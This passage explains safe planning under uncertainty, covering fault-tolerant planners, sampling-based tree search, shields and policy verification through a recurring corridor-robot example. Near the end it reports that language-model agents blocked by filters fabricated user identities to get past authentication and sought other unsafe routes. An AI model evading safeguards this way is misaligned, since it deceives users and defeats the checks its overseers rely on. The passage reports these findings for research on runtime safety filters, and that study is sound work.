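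If Safe-Planner tries the version without slips first, it proposes four walks, then works back from the stairwell, much as PRP does, until the robot steps in before column 3. If it tries the version with constant slips first, its first plan brings the robot to lane 4 before the robot leaves column 2, and Safe-Planner completes the policy without meeting a dead end.

A version of the problem that keeps only one outcome per action may have no solution even when the original problem does. Suppose the goal is to make both *x* and *y* true, and the only action makes one or the other true at random. Repeating the action works, but neither single-outcome version has a solution. Safe-Planner therefore keeps, as a last resort, a version that treats every outcome as a separate action. Mokhtari and colleagues prove that Safe-Planner finds a strong cyclic policy whenever one exists, if the deterministic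 planner it uses is sound and complete. Ignoring some outcomes at first doesn't weaken this guarantee, but the worst-case running time is still exponential.

The method works well where many short plans rely on luck. Safe-Planner solved all 60 problems in the islands domain and all 50 in miner, while PRP solved 31 and 14. When Mokhtari and colleagues switched off the single-outcome versions, Safe-Planner solved only 9 islands problems and 16 miner problems. In the triangle tireworld, however, Safe-Planner solved 3 of 40 problems, while PRP solved them all. Safe-Planner records dead ends one complete state at a time, whereas PRP generalises them. The comparison favours Safe-Planner somewhat, because Mokhtari and colleagues chose the better of two orderings for each domain.

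### Tolerating a limited number of faults

Another way to reduce the work is to assume that only a limited number of faults will occur. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, observe that uncertainty in real systems often comes from rare errors in actions that otherwise have a single predictable result. They give each action one primary effect, its normal result, and a set of secondary effects, which are faults. For example, a two-engine aircraft tolerates one fault because it can recover from the failure of one engine but perhaps not of both.

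The exact definition adds a fault counter *f* to the state. For a limit of *k* faults, an action can lead from (*s*, *f*) to

- (*s′*, *f*), if *s′* is the result of its primary effect;
- (*s′*, *f* + 1), if *s′* is the result of a fault and *f* < *k*.

A *k*-fault-tolerant plan is a strong policy for this new problem. As long as at most *k* faults occur during the run, it guarantees that the agent reaches the goal and, if fail states count as dead ends, never enters one. The model excludes faults beyond the *k*th, so the guarantee ends if another occurs.

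In the corridor, the faults are slips. A robot that leaves column 2 from lane 2 has three walks ahead and tolerates one slip. From lane 3 it tolerates two, and from lane 4 all three. The first walk can also slip, so the plan from column 1, lane 2 depends on the limit for the whole trip:

| Slips tolerated on the whole trip | Steps in before column 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | one |
| 3 | two |
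| 4 | two, or three after a slip on the first walk |

A fixed list of actions is enough for up to three slips. Only the last row, which covers every possible outcome, needs a policy that chooses later actions based on the outcome of the first walk.

Tolerating even one fault can be hard. In a model of NASA's Deep Space One probe, Jensen and colleagues could include only two of four possible errors, because the electrical system lacked the redundancy to recover from the others. They also warn against the shortcut of making one plan and then using a deterministic planner to find a recovery from each fault along it. This only tests whether that plan tolerates a fault. If it doesn't, the planner has to try another plan, and may have to try many.

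### Why a limit on faults makes planning easier

With a limit on faults, the imaginary opponent can interfere at most *k* times. In a second paper titled *Fault Tolerant Planning*, Domshlak (2013) proved that under this limit the problem has the same complexity as deterministic planning if each action has at most one fault-free outcome.

Under this condition, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The algorithm guesses the plan one action at a time, following the fault-free outcomes. For every possible fault along the way, it calls itself from the resulting state with one fewer fault allowed. Only about *k* calls are unfinished at any moment, and each stores one state and a step counter. Savitch's method can replace the guessing with a systematic search that still needs only polynomial memory. The result also holds if *k* grows polynomially with the length of the problem description.

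If runs have polynomial length and *k* is a constant, the problem is in NP, because the whole policy is short enough to write down. In the corridor with twenty unreliable lamps, if a lamp staying off counts as a fault, only 211 of the more than a million possible lamp patterns contain at most two faults. In general, if runs have at most *L* steps and actions have at most *b* outcomes, the number of runs with *i* faults grows no faster than (*bL*)ⁱ, which is polynomial for a fixed *i*.

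Planning is EXPTIME-hard again, whatever *k* is, if actions may have two fault-free outcomes instead of one, as when a sensor reading can give either of two normal results. This is because the planner must cover unlimited branching even when there are no faults. Two outcomes are enough because a short chain of two-outcome actions can imitate an action with many.

*Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* (Pineda, Lu and colleagues, 2013) reports the same growth in experiments with probabilistic outcomes. Adding possible errors to the model dramatically increased the number of reachable states and made the LAO* algorithm much slower. Planning for a limited number of faults, and replanning when more occurred, gave near-optimal performance in two test domains.

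*Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) places this method and FF-Replan in one family of methods, which treat up to *l* outcomes of each action as normal and plan for at most *k* occurrences of the other outcomes. The first version of FF-Replan has *l* = 1 and *k* = 0. Raising either number could improve performance.

However, resetting the fault limit each time the robot replans doesn't extend the safety guarantee. Suppose the robot plans for one slip and replans after each slip. It can still step in if it slips on the first walk, but if it slips while walking out of column 2 in lane 2, it ends up in lane 1 of column 3, where no plan tolerates another slip.

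### Turning fault tolerance into deterministic planning

Domshlak also showed how to translate the problem so that an ordinary deterministic planner finds the main plan and all the recoveries in a single search. The translation is efficient and exact if each action has exactly one fault-free outcome and the number of outcomes per action stays below some constant.

If each action has at most one possible fault, the new problem contains *k* + 1 copies of all the facts. Copy *i* describes the situation after *i* faults. When the planner applies an action in copy *i*, two things happen:

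- Copy *i* changes as it would without a fault.
- Copy *i* + 1 receives the situation that a fault would have produced, and becomes "open", meaning that the planner still has to reach the goal from there. The last copy has no successor, so actions there have only their fault-free outcome.

The planner must always work on the open copy with the highest number. It closes a copy when the goal holds there, which frees it for the next possible fault. The task is complete when copy 0 is closed. With up to *b* outcomes per action, the construction needs *k*(*b* − 1) + 1 copies.

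Suppose a robot has one spare tyre, and moving either succeeds or leaves it in place with a flat. For *k* = 1, the only plan is to move in copy 0, change the tyre in copy 1, move in copy 1, close copy 1 and close copy 0. As a policy, this means the robot moves and, if it gets a flat, changes the tyre and moves again. In the corridor, the translated plan for one slip has ten walks and five closing actions, although the robot never walks more than four times. The other walks are in branches that follow a slip.

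The resulting policy doesn't have to count faults while the agent acts. If the policy has different actions for the same state depending on how many faults have occurred, the agent can always take the one meant for fewer faults, since it tolerates more of them later. The agent may then take more actions than it needs to. Suppose a robot plans for two slips, slips on its first walk and steps back to lane 2. It could safely walk on, because the plan allows for only one more slip, but without a counter it steps in again.

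Domshlak tested the translation on 30 grid maps where some roads could cause a flat tyre and spares were limited. Only one of the maps had a strong policy. With *k* = 1, a deterministic planner settled every translated problem within half a minute, either by finding a plan or by proving that none exists. A planner for uncertain outcomes that worked directly on the version with the fault counter settled only eight, given ten minutes per problem.

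### Actions that fail for good

Some faults don't go away when the agent tries again. A road may be closed all day, or a filling station may be out of fuel. Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues (2023), in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, assume that a failed action changes nothing and that the agent can't use it again during the task. They define how many such failures a state tolerates:

- A goal state tolerates any number.
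- Any other state tolerates zero failures if some plan leads from it to the goal.
- It tolerates *k* failures if the agent has an action *a* such that the next state tolerates *k* if *a* succeeds, and the current state tolerates *k* − 1 without *a* if it fails.

Their algorithm, RESPLAN, asks a deterministic planner for a plan and checks its states from the last to the first. At each state, it removes the plan's next action and tests whether the agent could still cope with one fewer failure. If a state fails the test, later plans avoid it. RESPLAN also infers that if the agent can't cope with *k* failures from a state without a certain action, it can't cope with *k* + 1 failures from that state when the action is available.

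Aineto and colleagues compared RESPLAN with two FOND planners, which received a translation of the same 136 problems. Each run had 30 minutes.

| Failures tolerated | Plans found by RESPLAN | By MyND | By FOND-SAT | Proofs by RESPLAN that no plan exists | By MyND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 19 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 41 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 15 |

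RESPLAN is clearly better at finding plans, while MyND is better at proving that no plan exists when *k* is large. Without assuming fairness, RESPLAN's plans guarantee that the agent can still reach the goal after up to *k* failures, but only if those failures leave the state unchanged. The guarantee doesn't cover slips, because a slip moves the robot. If walks in the corridor could fail permanently instead, no plan would tolerate even one failure, because the robot has no other action in columns 3 and 4.

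### When one cause produces several faults

A limit of *k* faults does not give the probability that a plan will succeed. Jensen and colleagues argue that a fault-tolerant plan may be very likely to succeed if errors are infrequent, but this also depends on whether faults occur independently. For example, an aircraft may be able to fly after either engine fails, but contaminated fuel can stop both.

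Suppose the corridor floor is wet in one run out of ten, and the robot slips on every walk in those runs and never in the others. The probability of a slip on any one walk is still 0.1. A robot that leaves column 2 from lane 3 can tolerate two slips. If slips were independent, it would fall in 0.1 per cent of runs, but here it falls in 10 per cent, because it slips on every walk whenever the floor is wet. Tolerating two slips is therefore no safer than tolerating one, and only lane 4 is safe.

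RESPLAN has the same problem. On one of Aineto and colleagues' maps, a traveller in town D can reach the goal by car, by train, or by driving to town F and taking a train from there. The plan tolerates two failures, but two events, a closed road and a rail strike, cause three failures and leave the traveller without a route.

Modellers can often repair this by counting a common cause as one fault, instead of counting each of its effects. In the corridor, the first slip could make the fact "the floor is wet" true, and slipping would then be the normal outcome of every later walk. A plan that tolerates one fault must now cope with a series of slips, so the robot has to reach lane 4 before it leaves column 2. Each kind of walk, on a dry floor or a wet one, still has exactly one fault-free outcome, so Domshlak's translation still works. The repair covers only the common causes that the modeller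 has thought of.

Independent faults can also exceed a fixed limit if the run is long. With twenty walks and a 0.1 probability of slipping on each, about a third of runs contain more than two slips.

### One outcome for the goal, every outcome for safety

A planner can avoid choosing *k* by treating the goal and the safety constraint differently. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023), in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, do this in an extension of Tumato, a planner that translates its task into constraints and passes them to a general solver. Each action has one nominal effect, which is the intended one, and any number of alternative effects. When Tumato plans for the goal, it assumes that every action has its nominal effect. When it checks safety, it considers all the effects:

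allowed(*a*, *s*) ⇔ every nominal or alternative effect of *a* in *s* satisfies every safety rule

Vermaelen and Holvoet's example is a factory robot that carries workpieces on a small conveyor belt. One rule requires the belt to be off whenever the robot is in the passage between workstations. The robot therefore stops the belt before entering the passage, where otherwise it would leave the belt running for use at the next station. Without the rule, a modeller would have to ban every action that could bring a running belt into the passage, and could easily miss one.

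The safety test checks only one step ahead, so in the corridor it allows the walk from column 3, lane 2. But Tumato also requires an allowed action in every valid state, and column 4, lane 1 has none, so it returns no policy and reports that state as the cause. The modeller would in effect have to do backward propagation by hand, excluding that state, forbidding the robot to enter it, and repeating this for the other two unsafe states in columns 3 and 4.

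Once Tumato finds a policy for such a model, the robot stays safe under every listed effect, however often the alternative ones occur. It is guaranteed to progress towards the goal only if nominal effects occur often enough. Vermaelen and Holvoet accept this weaker guarantee because they don't want a robot to rely on accidents to finish its task. Unlisted effects can still put the robot in danger. The policy then restores safety if it can do so in a single step, and Tumato warns the modeller in advance about states where it can't.

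Ignoring outcomes when planning for the goal doesn't lower the worst-case complexity, because avoiding fail states is EXPTIME-complete even without a goal. Tumato also solves a separate constraint problem for each state. It took two to three seconds for a model with 32 states and about 75 seconds for one with 2,688, so the corridor with thirty lamps would be far too large for it.

The division of labour is still useful when a planner has some other way to find the unsafe region. Once the planner has deleted the actions that might lead there, as for a safe best-effort policy, it can simplify the problem in any way when planning for the goal. If FF-Replan could choose only from the permitted actions in the corridor, its shortest plan would bring the robot to lane 4 before it left column 2. The robot would never fall, even though FF-Replan ignores slips.

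## Sampling outcomes and filtering actions during execution

Even a planner that tolerates only a few faults needs a list of every action's possible outcomes. Many systems have no such list but do have a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns one possible next state at random. A planner can use the simulator to try an action many times and average the results. These averages are a poor guide to rare failures, so designers often add a filter that blocks dangerous actions while the agent acts.

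### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a planner with a simulator can choose nearly optimal actions in a time that doesn't depend on the number of states. Their algorithm plans only for the agent's current state and starts afresh after every action:

1. For each of the *k* available actions, call the simulator *C* times and record the *C* resulting states.
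2. Do the same from each of those states, and continue until the tree is *H* steps deep.
3. Give the states at the bottom the value 0 and work back up. An action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of its *C* sampled results, where γ is the discount factor. A state's value is that of its best action.
4. Take the action with the highest value in the current state.

The running time is O((*kC*)^*H*). Suppose no reward is larger than *R* in absolute value, and the expected total reward must be within ε of the best possible. Kearns and colleagues prove that these settings are enough:

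- *V* = *R* / (1 − γ) and λ = ε(1 − γ)² / 4
- *H* = log(λ/*V*) / log γ, rounded up
- *C* = (*V*²/λ²) × (2*H* ln(*kHV*²/λ²) + ln(*R*/λ))

The number of states doesn't appear in any of them. If the corridor had thirty lamps that flickered at random, *C* samples would include almost none of the possible lamp patterns, but they would still give a good estimate of the average value of the next state, which is all the algorithm needs.

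The number of simulator calls grows exponentially with *H*. With two actions, ten samples and seven steps, the method already needs more than a billion calls. For two actions, γ = 0.9, *R* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's settings are *H* = 101 and *C* of about 8.6 trillion, so (*kC*)^*H* has more than 1,300 digits.

Kearns and colleagues suggest some ways to reduce the computation. Taking fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors less important, can reduce the running time to its square root. The planner can also merge identical states at the same depth, which would keep the original corridor's tree to at most 25 states per level.

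No algorithm that can access the problem only through a simulator can avoid exponential growth in general. The proof uses a binary tree of depth *H* with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Finding that leaf takes a number of simulator calls proportional to 2^*H*, even though every action in the tree is deterministic, because the simulator only runs forwards. A planner with a description of the tree could start at the reward and work back to the root in *H* steps. Uncertain outcomes increase the computation sparse sampling needs by enlarging its tree from *k*^*H* to (*kC*)^*H*.

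### Tree search with a limit on cost

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on hopeless actions as on promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search instead grows its tree where earlier simulations went well. *Planning Task Shielding* describes four steps, which the planner repeats until it runs out of time:

- Selection: follow the tree from the current state to a leaf.
- Expansion: add a new state below the leaf.
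- Simulation: estimate the new state's value, usually by simulating a run from there with some simple policy.
- Backpropagation: update the averages of all the states on the path.

UCT, a popular selection rule, picks the action with the highest score *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*√(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*)). Here *Q* is the average reward so far, *N*(*s*) counts visits to the state, *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the search tried the action there, and *c* is a constant. An action's second term grows each time the search visits the state and picks a different action, so the search eventually tries every action again.

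*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a tree of depth *D* on which UCT can run a number of simulations given by a tower of *D* − 1 exponentials before it settles on the best path. This is far worse than sparse sampling's single exponential, although UCT often does well in practice.

Ordinary tree search maximises expected reward. In a constrained MDP, the planner must also keep an expected cost, such as the probability of a fatal accident, below a threshold Δ. One earlier algorithm, CC-POMCP, multiplies the cost by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and adjusts the weight during the search. Until the weight is right, the search explores policies that are too cautious or too risky. Another, RAMCP, builds the tree without considering cost and then solves a linear program over it, so the tree may contain few safe policies.

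*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) stores a curve for each state in the tree instead of a single value. The curve gives the highest reward the agent can expect at each level of expected cost, estimated from the simulations so far. During backpropagation, the planner combines the curves of an action's outcomes, weighted by probability, and then keeps the best trade-offs among the actions.

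To choose an action, the planner finds the two corners of the curve whose costs, *c*₁ and *c*₂, are just below and just above Δ. It then takes the riskier action with probability (Δ − *c*₁) / (*c*₂ − *c*₁). For the robot in column 2, lane 2, with a 1 per cent limit, the corners are one step in (0.1 per cent risk) and walking at once (2.8 per cent). The formula gives 0.9 / 2.7 = 1/3, the same probability that the linear program found.

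The threshold Δ then has to change. If the coin selects walking, Δ becomes 2.8 per cent. After the walk, it becomes the remaining risk, which is 19 per cent if the robot slipped and 1 per cent if it didn't. With a slip probability of 0.1, these average 2.8 per cent, so the total risk is still within the original limit. Kurečka and colleagues show that both older algorithms can get this step wrong. RAMCP sometimes raises the threshold by too much on average and ends up ignoring the limit, while CC-POMCP can set thresholds that no policy can meet.

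For every ε > 0, enough simulations per decision provably keep Threshold UCT's expected cost below Δ + ε, provided that some policy meets the cost limit Δ. The theorem doesn't specify how many simulations are enough.

The tests compared Threshold UCT, RAMCP and CC-POMCP on mazes with gold and traps, and on a model of Manhattan traffic with about 10²¹ states, in which a driver accepts or refuses maintenance requests. On the large problems with a limit above zero, Threshold UCT met the limit in 80 to 100 per cent of configurations, while RAMCP met it in at most half. CC-POMCP was at least as safe as Threshold UCT on these problems, but in Manhattan it refused almost every request and earned as little as a tenth of the reward.

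The 80 to 100 per cent figure depends on a tolerance, because a configuration counted as a success if 300 runs gave statistical evidence that the expected cost was below Δ + 0.05. In Manhattan, Threshold UCT passed this test in every configuration, but its average cost was within Δ in only about 74 per cent of them. Some of the excess is probably chance, since the algorithm tries to use its whole budget. But in the mazes where a trap can destroy the robot, a tolerance of 0.05 allows five more lost robots in every hundred runs.

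A limit on expected cost still permits rare disasters, so some variants instead limit the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 1 per cent. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) offers guarantees, valid after a finite number of samples, about these rare, high costs.

### How many clean runs a safety limit requires

If a robot at column 2, lane 2, takes only one step in before it walks, it falls with probability 0.001. The chance that 100 independent simulated runs contain no fall is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, so a planner that relies on those runs will usually classify the policy as safe. Backward propagation detects the risk of a fall without any runs, as long as the model includes slipping as an outcome.

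Clean runs, meaning runs without a failure, limit how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If a policy fails with probability *p*, the probability that *N* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*N*. After *N* clean runs, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*, but we can't conclude that it is zero, however large *N* is. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs in total if one of them fails.

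The calculation is valid only if the policy was chosen before the test. If twenty policies each have a 1 per cent chance of failing on each run, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will complete a 300-run test without failing. A planner that tries many policies and keeps one that never failed therefore needs to test it on fresh runs. Tree search has the same weakness, because it favours actions whose samples happened to turn out well.

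The runs must also resemble reality. If the simulator never produces a wet floor, a million clean runs say nothing about wet floors.

### Shields

A designer can use a filter called a shield to restrict the agent to safe actions while it acts, instead of relying on test runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed the idea for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Without a shield, such an agent would have to fall into the stairwell to learn to avoid it.

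The designer first writes a small model that contains only what matters for safety. A program solves the safety game on this model, for example by backward propagation, and stores the actions that keep the agent in the safe region. The shield can then either give the agent a list of permitted actions before each decision, or check the agent's choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. If the robot proposes to walk from column 2, lane 2, the shield makes it step in instead.

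The check is a single lookup, but it takes the whole future into account. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The computation needed to build the shield depends on the small model, so the corridor's shield needs 25 states whether or not there are thirty lamps. The agent can be a neural network, a tree search or anything else, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how it chooses its actions.

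The guarantee depends on the small model. Alshiekh and colleagues use a function that gives each real state a label, such as the robot's column and lane. Every sequence of actions and labels that can occur in reality must also be possible in the model. The model can therefore leave out the lamps, but it must include every outcome that moves the robot. The agent must start in a safe state, and the shield needs correct labels. If a faulty sensor reports lane 4 when the robot is in lane 2, the shield will wrongly allow the robot to walk.

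If a walk can slip by two lanes but the model allows for only one, the shield permits a walk from column 4, lane 2, that can end in the stairwell. A model with too many outcomes is safe but may be useless. If the designer includes two-lane slips that never happen, then in the model even a robot that leaves column 2 from lane 4 could fall after two walks. Every state in columns 1 and 2 then counts as unsafe, so there is no safe action for the shield to allow at the start.

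### Shields that allow some risk

The same problem arises when dangerous outcomes are possible but very unlikely. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) therefore use probabilities to compute the risk of critical decisions in the safety-relevant part of an MDP, and block actions based on that risk. In their tests on Pac-Man and service robots, agents with a shield learned from orders of magnitude fewer episodes.

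A common type of filter blocks an action if taking it would raise the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor or amount. This limits the risk added by each decision but not the total risk over a run. For example, a robot that accepts a 1 per cent risk of falling at each of a hundred decisions has a 63 per cent chance of falling at least once.

A shield for absolute safety can block every unsafe policy without ever interfering with a safe one. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield of the kind they study can do both in every MDP when the limit on the probability of unsafe behavior over the whole run is strictly between 0 and 1.

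The proof needs only a few states. Chance sends an agent left or right with equal probability. On each side the agent can take a harmless action or a fatal one, and the limit on the risk of death is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one side meets the limit, but one that takes it on both sides doesn't. When an agent on the left proposes the fatal action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with a safe policy, while permitting fatal actions on both sides lets the unsafe policy through.

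*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes a shield that permits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This is possible because, with each action, the agent must also specify how to divide its remaining risk budget among the possible outcomes. In the example, the agent must decide before it moves whether to reserve the risk for the left or the right. The shield accepts a choice only if the expected budget after the action is no larger than the current one, much as Threshold UCT updates its threshold.

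Their shield also works when the probabilities are estimates. Suppose the robot has walked 100 times without slipping. A shield that assumes the slip rate is zero would let it walk anywhere. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields built from single estimates can break the safety limit. They instead compute a range for each probability that contains the true value with high confidence, and apply the budget rule to the worst case in that range. In this example, the range would extend to about 3 per cent by the 3/*N* rule.

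Heck and colleagues propose a shield that doesn't need budgets from the agent. It starts by permitting only the safest actions in each state. After each run, it checks the riskier actions it blocked. It permits one of them in future runs, after exactly the same history, if the most dangerous policy this would allow stays within the limit. These changes must wait until the run ends, because otherwise, in the example with two sides, the shield would permit the fatal action on the left in some runs and on the right in others, and an agent that always proposes it would always die.

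They compared this incremental shield with a classical shield, which permits no avoidable risk, and with a shield that lets each action add a fixed amount of risk. The table shows results for agents that had learned to pursue reward and ignore safety. Each cell gives the probability of failure, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

| Task | Limit | No shield | Classical | Fixed amount per action | Incremental |
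|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid with a pit | 10% | 12.5%, all | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Power management | 5% | 47.9%, all | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, all | 4.7%, 84% |
| Drone delivery, 1,859 states | 20% | 24.0%, all | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, all | 16.0%, 54% |
| Drone delivery, 87,000 states | 20% | 91.2%, all | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% |

The fixed-amount shield was the best choice in the last task, but in two others it blocked nothing and the agent broke the limit. The incremental shield never let the agent break the limit, and it could make at least 700 checks per second. However, it requires an exact model of the MDP, and it can need tens of thousands of recorded choices before it stops being overcautious.

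### Short lookahead and states with no permitted action

Even a small model can have too many states to solve in advance. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead evaluates actions during execution, looking only a limited number of steps ahead. This avoids computation for states the agent never comes near, but the shield can't detect dangers beyond those steps.

In the corridor, a shield that looks one step ahead allows the robot to walk from column 2, lane 2, because the robot can't reach the stairwell in one step. A two-step lookahead blocks that walk but still allows one from lane 3, which can lead to column 3, lane 2. A three-step lookahead blocks both walks. A longer narrow passage would need a longer lookahead, and each extra step can double the number of outcomes to check.

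Some recent methods replace the distant part of the lookahead with a learned estimate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to predict whether an "option", a skill that takes several steps, will finish safely. In a simulated city, agents using this method trained considerably more safely than agents with a step-by-step shield, and did the task equally well. But a learned estimate can be wrong, and the guarantee of *ProSh* (2025), another shield of this type, depends on the accuracy of its risk estimate. ProSh's theory also covers only deterministic environments.

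A short lookahead can also lead the agent into a state where the shield must block every action. This can't happen inside a fully computed safe region, because backward propagation marks any state without a permitted action as unsafe. But the agent can leave that region if the model omits an outcome or a sensor fails.

The shields of Heck and colleagues then choose the actions with the lowest achievable risk, and at least one such action always exists. A robot in column 3, lane 2, would walk on with a 1 per cent risk of falling. A shield without probabilities cannot rank actions by risk, so the designer has to provide a fallback, such as an emergency stop or a call to a human operator. Stopping only helps if it is safe, and the robot in the corridor cannot stand still.

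### Filters for language-model agents

A language-model agent receives instructions in ordinary language and decides for itself which tools to use, so nobody has a complete model of its actions. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) learns a small model from recorded runs. In the paper's main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three yes/no facts describe the situation: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from one combination of these facts to another, and uses the frequencies to estimate the probability that the current run will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

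Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Response to predicted danger | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevents most unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. Warnings preserve four fifths of the completed tasks and cut unsafe runs by about two thirds, but the agent can ignore them.

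A shield determines whether the agent can still avoid failure whatever happens, whereas ProbGuard estimates whether the agent will avoid failure if it behaves as it did in the recordings. ProbGuard may therefore interrupt an agent that could still avoid failure, and its estimates may be wrong if the agent starts to behave differently.

Wang and colleagues also based their estimates on only 30 recordings per task. They calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 recordings for an estimate to be within ten percentage points of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. In a second test, on simulated driving, a threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. A threshold of 0.7 caused a false alarm in every safe scenario.

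*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes tests on customer-service tasks in which agents kept trying after a filter blocked individual actions. The agents made up user identities to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes when the direct one was blocked. A shield could rule out those routes only if its model contained them, and it is rarely possible to list them all in advance for an agent that can write its own commands.

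## Checking a learned policy instead of constructing a safe one

A shield keeps the agent safe whatever policy it has learned, but it has to intervene whenever the policy makes a dangerous choice. Developers can also check that the policy is safe before using it. The policy is often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching goals and penalties for entering fail states. The penalties discourage failures but don't rule them out. Checking whether a trained policy can ever reach a fail state is easier, at least in theory, than determining whether any safe policy exists.

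### Without choices, only reachability remains

Once the policy is fixed, the planner has no moves left in the game against the imaginary opponent. The rule for the value of a state loses its minimum:

V^π(*s*) = max over outcomes *s′* of V^π(*s′*)

Here *s′* ranges over the states that π(*s*), the policy's action in *s*, can lead to. The policy is unsafe from *s* exactly when some sequence of outcomes leads to a fail state. Savitch's method can search for such a sequence in polynomial memory, as it does for deterministic plans, provided that evaluating the policy also takes only polynomial memory. Checking a policy is therefore in PSPACE, whereas deciding whether a safe policy exists is EXPTIME-complete.

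Adding probabilities doesn't raise the complexity class. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* proves that deciding whether a given controller succeeds with more than a required probability is PSPACE-complete when the controller is no larger than the problem's description. Finding a controller of that size that succeeds this often is also PSPACE-complete. Training doesn't get around the EXPTIME-hardness of the general problem, because some solvable problems most likely have no successful policy small enough to fit in a network of moderate size. For those problems, a check would reject any such network that training produced.

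A check that uses polynomial memory can still take exponential time. For example, if the corridor's thirty lamps flickered at random, the safe policy would reach nearly 14 billion states instead of 14.

### Why neural networks are hard to check

A computer can evaluate a small network on one state almost instantly. When there are too many states to try, the checker has to reason about many at once, for example to determine whether the network ever selects the walk action at column 2, lane 2, under any lamp pattern. In a ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is a linear function, but 64 neurons allow up to 2⁶⁴ patterns. The basic satisfiability problem for such networks is to decide whether some input and its output meet given linear conditions.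 *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) includes a proof that this problem is NP-complete.

Checking a learned policy can be hard even when its network is narrow. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies networks with only four neurons per layer, applied repeatedly, as when a controller acts at every time step. Deciding whether the output can enter a given region is NP-complete if the number of steps is at most polynomial in the input length, NEXPTIME-complete if the step limit is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit.

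The undecidability depends on exact real numbers, since the digits of a single number between 0 and 1 can store the whole tape of a Turing machine. A planning problem with finitely many yes/no facts cannot store an unbounded tape, so the check stays in PSPACE. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a matching result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, who proved PSPACE-completeness for networks that compute with limited precision and must meet conditions on individual bits.

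### Searching for runs that fail

Developers can also look for failing runs without trying to prove that none exist. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) presents a testing pipeline that finds such runs and then locates the decisions responsible.

Random runs of a reasonably good policy seldom fail. Suppose the robot has learned to step in only as far as lane 3 in column 2 before it walks on. If each walk slips with probability 0.1, one run in a thousand ends in the stairwell. The pipeline therefore uses fuzzing, in which the policy still picks the actions but the test program picks the outcomes. The program favours outcomes that seem closest to a fail state, and it uses the formula that defines the fail states to estimate this distance. For a condition such as *x* + *y* ≤ 3, the distance is the difference between the two sides. The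 program adds the distances of conditions joined by "and" and takes the smallest of those joined by "or". If several outcomes tie, it can look further ahead.

In the corridor the distance is the lane number, so the program picks a slip on every walk and finds a failing run at the first attempt:

1. Column 1, lane 2: walk and slip.
2. Column 2, lane 1: step in.
3. Column 2, lane 2: step in.
4. Column 2, lane 3: walk and slip.
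5. Column 3, lane 2: walk and slip.
6. Column 4, lane 1: walk and slip into the stairwell.

Jain's team ran five versions of the search 1,000 times on each problem. Where outcomes were uncertain, searches using the distance estimate generally found many more failing runs than searches choosing uniformly at random. Unlimited lookahead found the most failing runs but took by far the longest. In blocksworld, no version found a failing run.

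### Locating the fault

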